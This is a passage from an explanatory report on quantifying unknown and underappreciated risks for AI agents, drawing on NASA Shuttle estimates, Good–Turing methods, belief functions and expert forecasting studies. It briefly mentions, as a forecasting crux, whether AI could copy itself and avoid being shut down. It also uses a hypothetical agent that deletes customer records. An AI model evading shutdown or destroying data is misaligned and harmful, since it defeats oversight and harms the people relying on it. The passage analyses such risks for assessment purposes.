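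For 2,000 failures and 95% confidence, the guaranteed error is about 11 percentage points, so the company can conclude only that the chance of a new type is below about 12%. It would need roughly 700,000 failures to reduce the guaranteed error to 0.6 points. The guarantee covers every possible pattern of failures, so the actual error will usually be much smaller.

The estimate also depends on how the company defines a type. Pal, Bhattacharya and Singh (2026), in *Blind-Spot Mass*, show this with data from sensors that people wore while walking, sitting or doing other activities. When states were defined by activity alone, one dataset contained 14. Adding the sensor's tilt raised this to 44, and adding the intensity of movement raised it to 78. As the same observations spread over more states, a larger share fell in states with too few examples. With the finest categories, about 95% fell in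 states seen fewer than five times. The paper presents its measure as a Good–Turing method, but its experiments use the observed frequencies directly, which give unseen states a probability of zero. The result is still a useful warning, because a company could halve its apparent share of new failures by merging types that happened once.

Recent work on language models has applied the method to text rather than harm. *Forking* uses it to estimate the chance that a passage continues in a way that did not appear in the training data. The estimate rose and fell roughly in line with actual novelty but was too low overall. Text is a favourable case because researchers can collect enormous samples and check the estimate against passages they have held back.

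The method assumes that each failure is an independent draw from a fixed set of possibilities, and failures of an AI system fit these assumptions less well. If attackers are trying to break the system, they will look for new attacks as soon as the developer blocks the old ones, so the next failure is more likely to be new than one would estimate from the record. Changing how the system is used has a similar effect. The company can learn little from the 2,000 failures about what will happen after it lets the agent make payments, because none of them involved payments.

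Rare, severe harms are a problem for the estimate even if nothing changes. The 0.6% is a share of failures, and those failures could all be odd formatting errors. A disaster that makes up one failure in ten million would hardly affect the estimate and would almost certainly be absent from the record. Pal and colleagues propose a version that weights each state by its consequences, but nobody can weight a type of failure that nobody has imagined. The company can use Good–Turing to decide whether to keep looking for new types of failure, but to fill in the catch-all row, it would also need to know how many of the new types will be disastrous.

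### What happened to earlier estimates

Older technologies provide evidence about disasters because people estimated their risks and then operated them for decades. Benjamin, Dezfuli and Everett, in *Developing Probabilistic Safety Performance Margins for Unknown and Underappreciated Risks*, used this history to work out how much NASA should add to a calculated risk. Engineers on NASA projects routinely keep a reserve for cost, schedule and weight, but safety policies had not required one for the probability of an accident.

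The Space Shuttle is their main case. These are some of the estimates of the chance of losing the crew on one flight.

| Source of the estimate | Date | Chance per flight |
|---|---|---|
| Engineering judgement, by the firm J. H. Wiggins | 1982 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| Analysis that relied more on failure data, by the firm SERA | 1983 | about 1 in 35 |
| NASA's first in-house PRA, limited in scope | 1995 | 1 in 131 |
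| Unpublished NASA update | 1998 | 1 in 234 |
| Full PRAs after the loss of Columbia | 2003–2010 | 1 in 61 to 1 in 90 |

In *Shuttle Risk Progression*, Hamlin (2011) used the final model and 30 years of experience to recalculate the risk at earlier dates. The recalculated risk for the first flight, in 1981, was about one in 12. The 1982 estimate was therefore too low by a factor of 80 to 800, and the 1983 estimate by a factor of about three. The later estimates are not directly comparable with the one in 12 because they describe a Shuttle that NASA had made safer.

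The recalculated figure comes from a model too, but it fits what happened. At one in 12, NASA should have expected to lose about two shuttles in the first 25 flights, and it lost one, Challenger. If the risk had been one in 1,000, the chance of losing any shuttles in those flights would have been about 2.5%.

Benjamin and colleagues then estimated how much of the risk a careful analyst would have missed before the accidents. They replaced the recalculated model's figures for the causes of the two losses with the much lower current ones. The comparison suggested that the true risk just before the Challenger accident was about five times what a detailed PRA would have predicted. This factor is a reconstruction, because NASA had made no such PRA at the time. The error in the 1982 estimate was far larger.

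Neither loss came from an entirely unknown scenario. Engineers knew that the rubber seals in the Shuttle's boosters could fail in the cold, as they did on Challenger, and that foam from the fuel tank could damage the orbiter, as it did on Columbia. Benjamin and colleagues class both as "underappreciated". Their margin therefore covers bad estimates of listed scenarios as well as scenarios missing from the list, so an analyst who put all of it in the catch-all row would overstate the unlisted risk.

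Other evidence points to factors of a similar size. Of 75 early launches by 15 rocket systems, 28% failed, about four times the 7% failure rate for all launches in the larger group of 19 systems. For reactors, Benjamin and colleagues count three accidents with core melting in 15,080 reactor-years, or about one in 5,000, which is four times the rate estimated in the Reactor Safety Study. This comparison is loose because Chernobyl was a Soviet design that the study had not examined, and because the count treats Fukushima as one accident although three reactors melted down. If we count those reactors separately, the ratio is between six and seven.

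Benjamin and colleagues used this history to write guidelines for new systems. The table gives the ratio of the extra risk that is unknown or underappreciated to the risk the analyst has calculated.

| Ratio of extra risk to calculated risk | Kind of system | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | At least 125 uses, and the risk has levelled off | Several rockets after 125 flights |
| About 1 | Familiar technology, little time pressure, safety ahead of cost | Delta rocket, first 75 flights |
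| About 2 | New technology and significant time pressure, but safety ahead of cost and an inclusive management | The Shuttle, if its later improvements had been in place from the start |
| About 4 | The same, but cost or schedule matters at least as much as safety, and management tends to be hierarchical | The Shuttle, first 75 flights |
| Up to 9 | New technology, extreme time pressure, cost or schedule well ahead of safety | Soyuz and Molniya rockets, first 75 flights |

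They consider a ratio of four typical for a complex system with little or no operating experience. This is the closest thing in the literature to an estimate for the size of the "ample buffer" that Wisakanto and colleagues recommend for AI. In the software example, the analyst expects losses of at least $30 million to occur 0.01 times a year. Multiplying that frequency by a ratio of two gives the 0.02 in the catch-all row. At $50 million per loss, this adds $1 million a year to the expected loss. A ratio of four would add $2 million, and a ratio of nine would add $4.5 million.

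But the multiplier adds the smallest allowance for missing harms to the least complete list. If the analyst had overlooked the theft of payment details, the calculated frequency of losses that large would have been zero, and multiplying it by four would still have given zero. Benjamin and colleagues guard against this by limiting their guidelines to cases where the calculated risk agrees with full PRAs of similar systems that have long operating records. Developers of AI agents have no such systems to compare with, so the range of one to nine is at best a rough guide for them.

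The extra risk also does not automatically shrink with experience. Benjamin and colleagues fitted curves in which the total risk halves about every 40 flights, but Hamlin found that the Shuttle's risk barely declined over its first 25 flights and then fell in steps, after accidents had shown engineers what to fix. Changes could also raise the risk. When NASA stopped using Freon to apply the tank's foam, more debris hit the orbiter, and the estimated risk rose by about 80%. AI developers change their systems far more often than NASA changed the Shuttle.

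### When the calculation itself is wrong

A multiplier of four makes little difference to a claim that a catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance of happening. For claims like that, the larger worry is that the reasoning contains a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, argue that a calculated probability tells us how likely the event is if the argument behind it is sound. With X for the catastrophe and A for "the argument is sound", the full probability is:

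P(X) = P(X|A) × P(A) + P(X|not A) × P(not A)

Suppose a model estimates the chance of a catastrophe at one in a million, but there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the argument behind it has a serious flaw, in which case the chance of catastrophe is one in 100. The case where the argument is sound contributes almost one in a million to the total risk, and the case where it is flawed contributes ten in a million, for a total of about 11 in a million. Most of the risk therefore comes from the possibility of a flaw. If the model's estimate had been one in 100, the same possibility would have changed the total very little.

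Ord and colleagues consider other flaws besides missing scenarios, and they distinguish errors of theory, modelling and calculation. When American scientists tested a hydrogen bomb at Bikini Atoll in 1954, they expected four to eight megatons and got 15, because their model left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. Lord Kelvin calculated that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old, and he could not have listed radioactivity as a source of error because nobody yet knew that radioactive decay was heating the Earth.

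To gauge how often arguments are flawed, Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in 1,000 and one in 100 papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. They treat this as a minimum because many flawed papers are never retracted. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, which found errors in about 11% of the statistical results, though most were slips in rounding or copying. A flaw rate of one in 1,000 therefore looks optimistic for a long risk calculation. If an AI developer multiplies ten factors to reach a risk of one in a million, and each factor has an independent 1% chance of being badly wrong, the chance that at least one is wrong is nearly 10%.

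The other new term, the probability of catastrophe if the argument fails, is much harder to estimate, and the result depends heavily on it. The table keeps the calculated risk at one in a million and the chance of a flaw at one in 1,000.

| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Combined probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 1.1 in a million |
| 1 in 100 | 11 in a million |
| 1 in 10 | 101 in a million |

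One way to think about this number is to ask what a reasonable person would have believed without the argument. Dropping a pencil could not plausibly destroy the world, so a flaw in a proof that pencils are safe is no reason to worry. Ord and colleagues make a similar point in reply to the objection that their method would forbid everything. For an AI system more capable than any before it, people disagree about what to believe without the argument, and the formula can't settle that disagreement.

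Their main case is particle physics. Before the American collider RHIC began operating, physicists calculated that the chance that it would create a form of matter that would consume the Earth was below two in a billion per year. The argument had about 30 steps. If each step had a one-in-10,000 chance of being wrong, the chance of at least one error would be 0.3%, over a million times the calculated risk. The argument did contain a flaw, because the physicists had treated the Earth's long survival as evidence of safety, but nobody would be alive to do the calculation on a planet that had not survived. Tegmark and Bostrom pointed this out after the collider had run for five years.

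Their corrected limit was lower still, less than one in a trillion a year. Ord and colleagues argue that when an estimate is already close to zero, nearly every alternative is higher, which is their reply to the objection that a mistake could just as well mean the risk is smaller than the estimate. They are right on average, though the RHIC case shows that finding a flaw need not raise the estimate. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research (2017)* applies their reasoning to the Large Hadron Collider and concludes that the chance of a flawed safety assessment accounts for most of the upper limit on the risk.

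As a remedy, Ord and colleagues favour a second, independent argument. In their example, physicists gave three reasons why black holes from the Large Hadron Collider would not destroy the Earth: they would evaporate, they could not lose their electric charge if they were stable, and similar black holes would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see. A disaster would require all three arguments to fail. But as with the two backups in the software example, analysts can multiply the chances of failure only if the arguments do not share a mistake.

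### Changing probabilities when a new possibility appears

Philosophers use a more general form of the catch-all category, the *catch-all hypothesis* that the truth is something nobody has proposed. Using Bayes' theorem to compare explanations requires specifying how likely the evidence is under each one, including the catch-all hypothesis. Kaplan and Garrick could do this for a record with no events, since any given frequency implies a definite chance of seeing none. For most other evidence, the likelihood under the catch-all hypothesis is harder to specify.

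Suppose some customer records disappear. The company's analyst thinks there is a 60% chance that the agent deleted them, a 30% chance that an employee did, and a 10% chance of an unknown cause. The analyst then finds a strange entry in the system's log that would have only a 1% chance of appearing if the agent or the employee were responsible. The probability of an unknown cause rises from 10% to about 85% if such a cause would produce the entry half the time, but stays at 10% if it would do so only 1% of the time. Nobody can say which is right without knowing what the unknown cause is. Ordinary Bayesian calculation still requires a number for this likelihood, whereas belief functions would let the analyst leave part of the probability unassigned.

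Analysts sometimes think of a new explanation after they have assigned probabilities. Bayes' theorem gives a way to revise the probabilities of explanations already on the list, but not to add new ones. *Reverse Bayesianism* (Karni and Vierø, 2013) proposes that adding a possibility should leave the ratios between the old probabilities unchanged. Suppose the analyst had considered only the agent and the employee, at two-thirds and one-third, and then realises that an intruder could have deleted the records. If the intruder gets 25%, the remaining 75% is split between the agent and the employee in the same two-to-one ratio, as 50% and 25%.

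The rule is appealing because merely thinking of an intruder seems to give no evidence about whether the agent or the employee is more likely to be the culprit. It would also be convenient for risk assessors, who could add a scenario without reassessing the relative probabilities of the others.

Steele and Stefánsson (2021) give a counterexample in *Belief Revision for Growing Awareness*. Someone sees their partner, who was supposed to be working late, enter their best friend's house, and concludes that the two are having an affair. Another friend suggests that they may be planning a surprise birthday party. This makes an affair less likely, even relative to a possibility the person had already considered, that the two are just good friends. The visit had looked suspicious only because nobody had thought of an innocent reason for it.

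The same thing can happen with the missing records. The analyst may have suspected the agent because the log showed it was active at the time. An intruder who could delete records might also be able to alter the log. Once the analyst realises this, the log is weaker evidence against the agent, and the two-to-one ratio should fall. One could keep the rule by restricting it to discoveries that do not affect the evidence for the old possibilities. But the assessor would then have to check that condition each time, which makes the rule much less convenient.

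The rows in a table of yearly frequencies do not have to add up to 100%, so adding a row does not automatically lower the other estimates. The assessor still has to check whether any old estimate assumed the new scenario was impossible. For example, if someone discovers that one command can delete both backups, the company needs a new row for that event and a new estimate for every scenario in which the second backup was supposed to help.

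The catch-all row also needs revising, and the direction depends on how the new scenario was discovered. If a planning exercise turned it up, the analyst can reasonably move some of the 0.02 from the catch-all row to the new one, since less is now missing. *Dark Speculation* bases its estimation method on moving events from "unimagined" to "imagined" in this way. But if the company learned of the scenario because it just happened, that is also evidence that the list was worse than the analyst thought. In the Good–Turing example, one more failure of a new type changes the record from 12 in 2,000 to 13 in 2,001 and raises the estimated chance of another surprise from 0.60% to 0.65%.

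## Expressing ignorance with more than one number

An estimate of 0.65% doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. The company in the Good–Turing example got that figure from 2,001 failures, with 13 types seen only once. A smaller company could get the same figure from 154 failures, with one type seen only once. If each company's next failure were of a new type, the larger company's estimate would rise to 0.70%, while the smaller one's would double to 1.3%. Someone given only the 0.65% figure couldn't tell which company needed more data before relying on its estimate.

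Analysts have tried to show the difference by giving a range, giving separate numbers for the evidence for and against a claim, or rating how good their knowledge is.

### Intervals and probability boxes

An analyst who gives an *interval* states a lowest and a highest value, but not which values in between are more likely. In the software example, the analyst had a range for each of the three numbers used to estimate the risk of permanently losing customer records. If those ranges are firm limits, the result also has firm limits.

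| Quantity | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands per year | 0.33 | 3 |
| Chance that the engineer misses one | 12.5% | 50% |
| Chance that the backup fails | 6.7% | 60% |
| Permanent losses of records per year | 0.003 | 0.9 |

The Monte Carlo simulation gave a much narrower range, from 0.009 to 0.27 a year, partly because it assumed that the errors were independent and would often cancel out. The interval doesn't depend on that assumption, so it still holds even if one optimistic engineer supplied all three estimates. But intervals widen quickly in a long calculation. If an analyst multiplies ten quantities, each known to within a factor of two either way, the highest possible result is about a million times the lowest.

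An analyst can also use an interval to express not knowing whether two failures are connected. If two backups each fail 20% of the time and their failures are independent, both will fail 4% of the time. If the analyst has no idea whether one command could delete both, the chance that both fail could be anything from zero, if the failures never coincide, to 20%, if they always do. Ferson, Nelsen and colleagues review methods for such calculations in *Dependence in probabilistic modeling Dempster-Shafer theory and probability bounds analysis*.

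A *probability box*, or p-box, puts limits on a whole distribution. The analyst draws an upper and a lower risk curve instead of a single one, and claims only that the true curve lies between them. This shows chance as the slope of the curves and ignorance as the gap between them.

For example, suppose the company knows only that thefts of payment details cost $30 million on average. The chance that a theft costs $150 million or more can't exceed 20%, because otherwise those thefts alone would push the average above $30 million. The chance could also be zero, so the box runs from 0 to 20% at $150 million. To run a simulation, the analyst would have to choose a particular distribution. An exponential distribution with the same average gives 0.7%, but that precision comes from the analyst's choice, since the company's data fit any figure up to 20%.

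*Constructing Probability Boxes and Dempster-Shafer Structures* (Ferson, Kreinovich and colleagues, 2003) collects ways to build p-boxes from data or theory. It also covers Dempster-Shafer structures, a closely related method that keeps the evidence for a claim separate from the evidence against it.

### Belief and plausibility

The statisticians Arthur Dempster and Glenn Shafer developed that method in the 1960s and 1970s. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, recommends it for AI. Lohn's example is a six-sided die of which someone has seen only three faces, one with a star and two blank.

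*Belief* in a star is the share of faces known to have one, or 1/6. *Plausibility* is 1 minus the share known to be blank. Two faces are known to be blank, so plausibility is 4/6. Someone who had to give a single probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible faces has a star. The gap between belief and plausibility, 3/6, is the share of faces that are hidden. It would shrink as the person saw more faces, and once all six were visible, belief, plausibility and the single probability would be equal.

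In general, the analyst lists the possibilities and divides a total weight of 1 among them and among groups of them. Weight on a group means that the answer is somewhere in the group but the evidence doesn't show where. With m(B) for the weight on a group B:

belief in A = the sum of m(B) over every group B that lies entirely within A

plausibility of A = the sum of m(B) over every group B that overlaps A

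For the die, "star" has a weight of 1/6, "blank" has 2/6, and the group "star or blank" has 3/6.

For a yes-or-no question such as whether AI will cause a catastrophe, Lohn writes the weights as a triplet [C, N, I], where C is certainty of catastrophe, N is certainty of no catastrophe, and I is ignorance. Lohn converts a triplet into a probability with p = C/(C + N), which gives 1/3 for the die, so two experts with very different triplets can report the same probability.

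| | [0.25, 0.75, 0] | [0.001, 0.003, 0.996] |
|---|---|---|
| Belief in catastrophe | 0.25 | 0.001 |
| Plausibility of catastrophe | 0.25 | 0.997 |
| Probability | 0.25/1 = 0.25 | 0.001/0.004 = 0.25 |

The expert on the left claims to have all the relevant evidence, and the one on the right claims to have almost none. A government that heard only "25%" from each would not know that more research might completely change the answer of the expert on the right.

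Because the formula leaves out I, using it means assuming that the missing evidence would divide between the two sides in the same ratio as the available evidence. That is a strong assumption when 99.6% of the evidence is missing. Philippe Smets, who later extended the theory, proposed that people who have to bet should split their ignorance equally among the possibilities. This would turn the triplet on the right into a probability of 0.499 and leave the other at 0.25. Nobody can therefore work out an expert's triplet from a single probability without knowing how the expert treats missing evidence. Lohn recommends also asking experts how strong the evidence is that the catastrophe will occur, and how strong the evidence is that it won't.

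### Combining evidence that conflicts

Dempster's rule combines evidence from independent sources. Lohn illustrates the problem of conflicting evidence with a murder that has a single culprit. Mrs. Peacock, a witness who is 80% reliable, accuses Colonel Mustard. Miss Scarlett, who is 75% reliable, accuses Professor Plum. An unreliable witness gives no information, so the 20% doubt about Mrs. Peacock is not evidence that Mustard is innocent.

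| Who is reliable? | Weight | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Only Mrs. Peacock | 0.8 × 0.25 = 0.20 | Mustard did it |
| Only Miss Scarlett | 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.15 | Plum did it |
| Neither | 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 | Undecided |
| Both | 0.8 × 0.75 = 0.60 | Impossible |

The 0.60 is the *conflict*. Under Dempster's rule, the analyst discards it and divides the other weights by the remaining 0.40, so that they add up to 1 again. This gives a belief of 0.5 that Mustard did it and 0.375 that Plum did, with 0.125 left undecided. Under Ronald Yager's alternative rule, the analyst counts the conflict as ignorance. Belief in Mustard's guilt is then only 0.20, but its plausibility is 0.85.

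The computer scientist Lotfi Zadeh objected that discarding the conflict can produce absurd results. In his example, one doctor is 99% sure a patient has meningitis, another is 99% sure it is concussion, and each gives the remaining 1% to a brain tumour. The tumour is the only diagnosis both consider possible, and its combined weight is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001. Dempster's rule discards the other 0.9999 and scales the 0.0001 up to 1, which makes a tumour certain even though both doctors thought it very unlikely.

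Defenders of the rule reply that the inputs are at fault. Each doctor gave the other's diagnosis no chance, and if both were right to do so, a tumour is the only possibility left. Ordinary probability theory gives the same answer. If the analyst allows a 1% chance that each doctor's opinion is worthless, belief in a tumour falls to about 1.5%, and meningitis and concussion get about 49% each. This is a good defence of the rule's logic, but a result that drops from 100% to 1.5% after such a small change is a poor basis for a decision. The patient's family would surely also want to know that the doctors almost completely disagreed.

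The choice of method matters just as much for forecasts about AI. Lohn imagines two experts who are 15% and 20% certain of a catastrophe. Their combined view depends on what the remaining 85% and 80% mean and on whether the experts have separate evidence.

| What the other 85% and 80% mean | Method | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster or Yager | 32% | 100% |
| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Dempster | 4% | 4% |
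| Certainty that there will be no catastrophe | Yager | 3% | 32% |
| The same, but both experts used the same evidence | Logarithmic pooling | 17% | 17% |

The 4% is lower than either expert's figure because Dempster's rule treats the two figures as independent evidence against a catastrophe. Logarithmic pooling is closer to averaging. With two experts counted equally, the analyst multiplies the weights they assigned, takes the square root and rescales the results. This method is probably better for most panels of AI experts, because they tend to read the same papers and test the same models. Lohn concedes that such varied and sometimes strange results from different methods are an important shortcoming.

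### Skeptical and concerned forecasters

Lohn thinks some of the disagreement about AI comes from imprecise questions, and uses a study of forecasters to show how. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues brought together 22 people with opposing views in April and May 2023. The 11 "skeptics" had all put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1% in an earlier forecasting tournament. Nine of them were superforecasters, people with excellent records of predicting world events. The 11 "concerned" participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Because the organisers chose people who disagreed, the gap between the groups doesn't show how much experts disagree in general.

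The main question was whether AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, meaning either extinction or a collapse in which the world economy stayed below $1 trillion a year, or the population below one million, for at least a million years. Lohn calls this event "extinction", which is narrower. Participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and debating online. In regular video calls, they summarised an opponent's views and looked for *cruxes*, questions whose answers would change their minds. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

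| | Median before | Median after | Range after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.0001% to 2% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 2.4% to 55% |

The concerned group's median forecast was 250 times the skeptics' at the start and still about 170 times at the end. The debate accounted for little of this change. Of the six concerned participants who lowered their forecasts, three did so because governments and the public had started to take AI more seriously that spring.

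Much of the disagreement between the two groups was about how soon AI would do severe harm, and whether that harm would amount to an existential catastrophe. Their estimates were much closer when they were asked about a wider set of severe harms over the next thousand years, to which the median skeptic gave 30% and the median concerned participant 40%. Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain the gap, since each group could summarise the other's arguments well. Different expectations for the next few years don't seem to explain it either. One of the best cruxes was whether evaluators would find by 2030 that AI could copy itself and avoid being shut down, but Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would close only about 5% of the gap on average.

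Lohn points out that the two groups could mathematically have had the same belief in catastrophe. The triplet [0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5] gives the skeptics' 0.001, and [0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998] gives the concerned group's 0.25. The groups would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much evidence is missing.

This is possible but unlikely. It would require concerned participants to think that 99.8% of the relevant evidence was missing and still answer 25%. They also gave reasons to expect a catastrophe, such as that many large mammals died out after humans arrived. Lohn accepts that the groups probably differed in belief too. But skeptics put less trust in theoretical arguments with many steps, so they may have seen ignorance where the concerned group saw evidence. To find out, the organisers would have had to ask participants how strong they thought the evidence was on each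 side.

### Judging the strength of knowledge

A simpler option is to keep the probability and add a judgement of the knowledge behind it. Terje Aven, a former president of the Society for Risk Analysis, has long argued for this. Under criteria that he and Roger Flage published in 2009, knowledge is strong only if all of these conditions hold:

- People understand the phenomena well and have models that predict them accurately.
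- Much reliable data exists.
- The assumptions are very reasonable.
- Experts broadly agree.

Knowledge is weak if even one of these conditions clearly fails, for example because reliable data doesn't exist or experts disagree. By this standard, the knowledge behind almost any estimate of catastrophic AI risk is weak. The label is a fair warning, but it won't help a developer decide which of 20 weak estimates to improve first.

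*Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) found that evaluations of AI hiring tools rarely give even basic information about uncertainty. Of 28 sets of published results, 21 gave single figures without any measure of how much they might vary, and none formally expressed ignorance.

The team then reanalysed an experiment in which language models ranked equally qualified job applicants whose names suggested different races and genders. They compared how often one model selected white men and Black men. A common legal rule of thumb treats the result as discriminatory if one group's selection rate is less than 80% of the other's. By that rule, the model discriminated in about 55% of cases. When the team lowered the threshold to 67%, the point at which the difference would be statistically significant, the figure fell to about 21%. Sampling error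 was only about one percentage point either way. They suggested reporting an interval from 19.67% to 56.70% and rated the knowledge behind it as weak, partly because the experiment greatly simplified real hiring.

Most of that interval comes from using two definitions of discrimination. This is ambiguity in Stirling's scheme. Running the model on another million applications would not narrow the interval, because people have to argue about which gap counts as discrimination. A reader who sees only "19.67% to 56.70%, weak knowledge" might reasonably conclude that the team needed more data.

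Wilson and colleagues also propose a one-page "report card" that sets out severity, chance variation and strength of knowledge separately, then gives an overall rating. They note that nobody has tested whether it helps readers. Their example suggests that the overall rating needs revision. The example rates "moderate harm" with "high uncertainty" as "very high risk", but the criteria they reproduce from Aven list moderate consequences with weak knowledge as an example of moderate risk.

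The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which reviews climate research for governments, keeps the two judgements on separate scales. Its likelihood scale attaches words to probabilities, so that "likely" means at least 66%, "very likely" at least 90% and "virtually certain" at least 99%. Its confidence scale runs from "very low" to "very high" and depends on the quality of the evidence and how well it agrees. In 2021, for example, the panel wrote that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would very likely cause between 2°C and 5°C of warming in the long run. It had high confidence in the lower limit but only medium confidence in the upper one. Giving the 90% range alone would have hidden that difference, which matters because the worst damage would occur at the upper end.

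The panel generally uses likelihood terms only for findings in which it has high confidence. AI assessors who did the same would give very few likelihoods for catastrophic risks.

### The Bayesian reply

Many statisticians think probability can already do all of this. A Bayesian would describe the two companies at the start of this section with distributions that both average 0.65%, narrow for the larger company and wide for the smaller one. The width would show how far each estimate should move after the next failure.

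This works well for failure rates but is harder to apply to a single event such as an existential catastrophe, which has no failure rate to be uncertain about. But a forecaster can still say how new information would change the estimate. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate this with a concerned participant whose forecast starts at 25%. The participant sees a 20% chance that some event will happen by 2030. If it does, the forecast will drop to 6.2%, and if it doesn't, the forecast will rise to 29.7%. The average of the two forecasts, weighted by how likely each is, is still 25%. Someone with firmer evidence for the same 25% would expect their forecast to change less.

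Lohn objects that a distribution has a definite shape, which the evidence rarely justifies. The objection is reasonable, and the $150 million theft shows how much the shape can matter. However, forecasters have had years of practice at checking probabilities against results and, as Lohn acknowledges, less practice with belief and plausibility. Ranges are also harder to check, because an expert who always answers "between 0 and 100%" will never be wrong.

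The stronger Bayesian argument is about decisions. The company must either use or reject an agent that saves $1 million a year in wages, and an interval of 0.002 to 0.2 a year for the catch-all row isn't enough to decide which. If the company compares expected losses with savings, using the agent makes sense only if the frequency is below 0.008 a year. A Bayesian would say that either choice implies a judgement about whether the frequency is below that threshold, and that the company should make this judgement openly.

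A single estimate of 0.02 is enough to make the decision, since it puts the expected loss above the savings. But the managers might not realise that their decision depends on a guess that could easily be ten times too high. It therefore seems sensible to give them both the estimate and the interval. The interval shows whether it is worth investigating further, and they can act on the estimate if they can't wait.

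### Ignorance about the list itself

All these methods start from a list of possibilities. The person with the die knew that it had six faces and that each was blank or had a star. If a hidden face had a skull on it, the weight on "star or blank" would be wrong. The ignorance in a triplet likewise means that one of the listed possibilities is true, but the evidence doesn't show which.

An analyst can make a list complete by definition, as Lohn does with "catastrophe" and "no catastrophe". But like the catch-all category, "catastrophe" includes events that nobody has described. Experts can assess the evidence only for the routes to catastrophe they have considered. If they have overlooked a route, they may become too certain that no catastrophe will happen.

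Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, in *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty*, count intervals and belief functions as ways to express quantifiable uncertainty. They distinguish this from *severe uncertainty*, which people cannot meaningfully quantify. Their main example of severe uncertainty is general-purpose AI, because its uses are hard to anticipate.

Dempster's rule discards conflict because, if the list is complete, contradictory evidence can't all be right. Smets's *open-world* version allows the truth to be missing from the list, and keeps the conflict as a separate weight on "none of these". For Zadeh's patient, that weight is 0.9999. This seems much better than concluding that the patient certainly has a tumour, because two confident doctors who contradict each other may well be looking at a disease that neither has thought of.

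The murder case is less encouraging. The weights are 0.20 for Mustard, 0.15 for Plum, 0.05 undecided and 0.60 for "none of these". Two fairly reliable witnesses each accused someone on the list, yet most of the weight is on someone who isn't on it. The conflict could just as well mean that one witness is lying, so an analyst can't tell from the 0.60 whether to look for new suspects or check the witnesses.

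The opposite error is more dangerous. If every expert overlooks the same scenario and they all agree, there is no conflict, so the method gives "none of these" zero weight. It can detect a gap in the list only when the gap causes experts to disagree.

Weight on "none of these" can warn that the list is incomplete, but that warning disappears once someone has to act. To turn beliefs into betting odds, Smets divided the undecided weight equally among the listed possibilities and then removed the weight on "none of these", since nobody can bet on an outcome that nobody has described. If Mustard and Plum are the only listed suspects, their odds are about 56% and 44%, leaving no chance that anyone else did it.

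## How the list and the estimates bias each other

Mustard's and Plum's odds add up to 100% because nobody else is on the list of suspects. People who estimate by judgement rather than by formula make a similar mistake when they give too little weight to whatever the list leaves out. In turn, the numbers people can obtain affect which risks they list.

### A car that won't start

In 1978 the psychologists Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein published *Fault Trees*, a set of experiments on how people judge lists of things that can go wrong. They showed college students a fault tree listing reasons a car might not start. The students estimated how many of every 100 starting failures came from each cause.

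One group saw a tree with six named branches, such as the battery and the fuel system, plus "all other problems". Two other groups saw trees with three of those six branches removed. The experimenters warned everyone in the instructions that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility.

The missing causes now belonged under "all other problems", so that entry should have grown by the amount the first group had assigned to the missing branches. The team repeated the test with professional mechanics, who averaged about 15 years of experience. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) gives the results.

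| Participants | Missing branches | "All other" on the full tree | What it should have become | What people gave it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students | Battery, fuel system, engine | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Students assigned most of the missing share to the branches that remained. For example, the first group with a shortened tree attributed 43% of failures to the battery, compared with 26% among those who saw the full tree.

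Slovic and colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive to the gaps as lay people, but in their figures the mechanics did a little better than that. With the same three branches missing, the students moved 16% of the missing share into "all other problems" and the mechanics moved 41%. However, only 29 mechanics took part, and they still overlooked more than half of what was missing.

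These participants were dividing up a fixed total of 100 failures, but in a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also thought that a car was less likely to fail to start. An assessor who fills in a catch-all row by intuition will therefore probably make both that row and the total too low. Researchers can measure this error for cars by comparing the answers with those for a fuller tree, but nobody has a fuller tree for AI.

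### Why naming a possibility makes it seem more likely

Amos Tversky and Derek Koehler proposed a general explanation in *Support Theory* (1994). They argued that people attach probabilities to descriptions of events, so two descriptions of the same event can get different probabilities. Each description has some amount of *support*, meaning how strong the evidence for it seems. The judged probability of A rather than B is then:

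support for A / (support for A + support for B)

*Unpacking* a category means replacing it with its named parts. This usually increases the category's support, either by reminding people of possibilities they had forgotten or by drawing attention to ones they already had in mind.

Suppose an analyst is estimating whether an AI agent's next serious failure will be a data leak or something else. If the leak has a support of 4 and "something else" has a support of 1, the analyst gives "something else" a probability of 1/5, or 20%. A colleague then replaces "something else" with "a deleted database, an unauthorised payment or any other failure". If each of these three parts has a support of 1, their total probability rises to 3/7, or 43%, without any new evidence about the agent.

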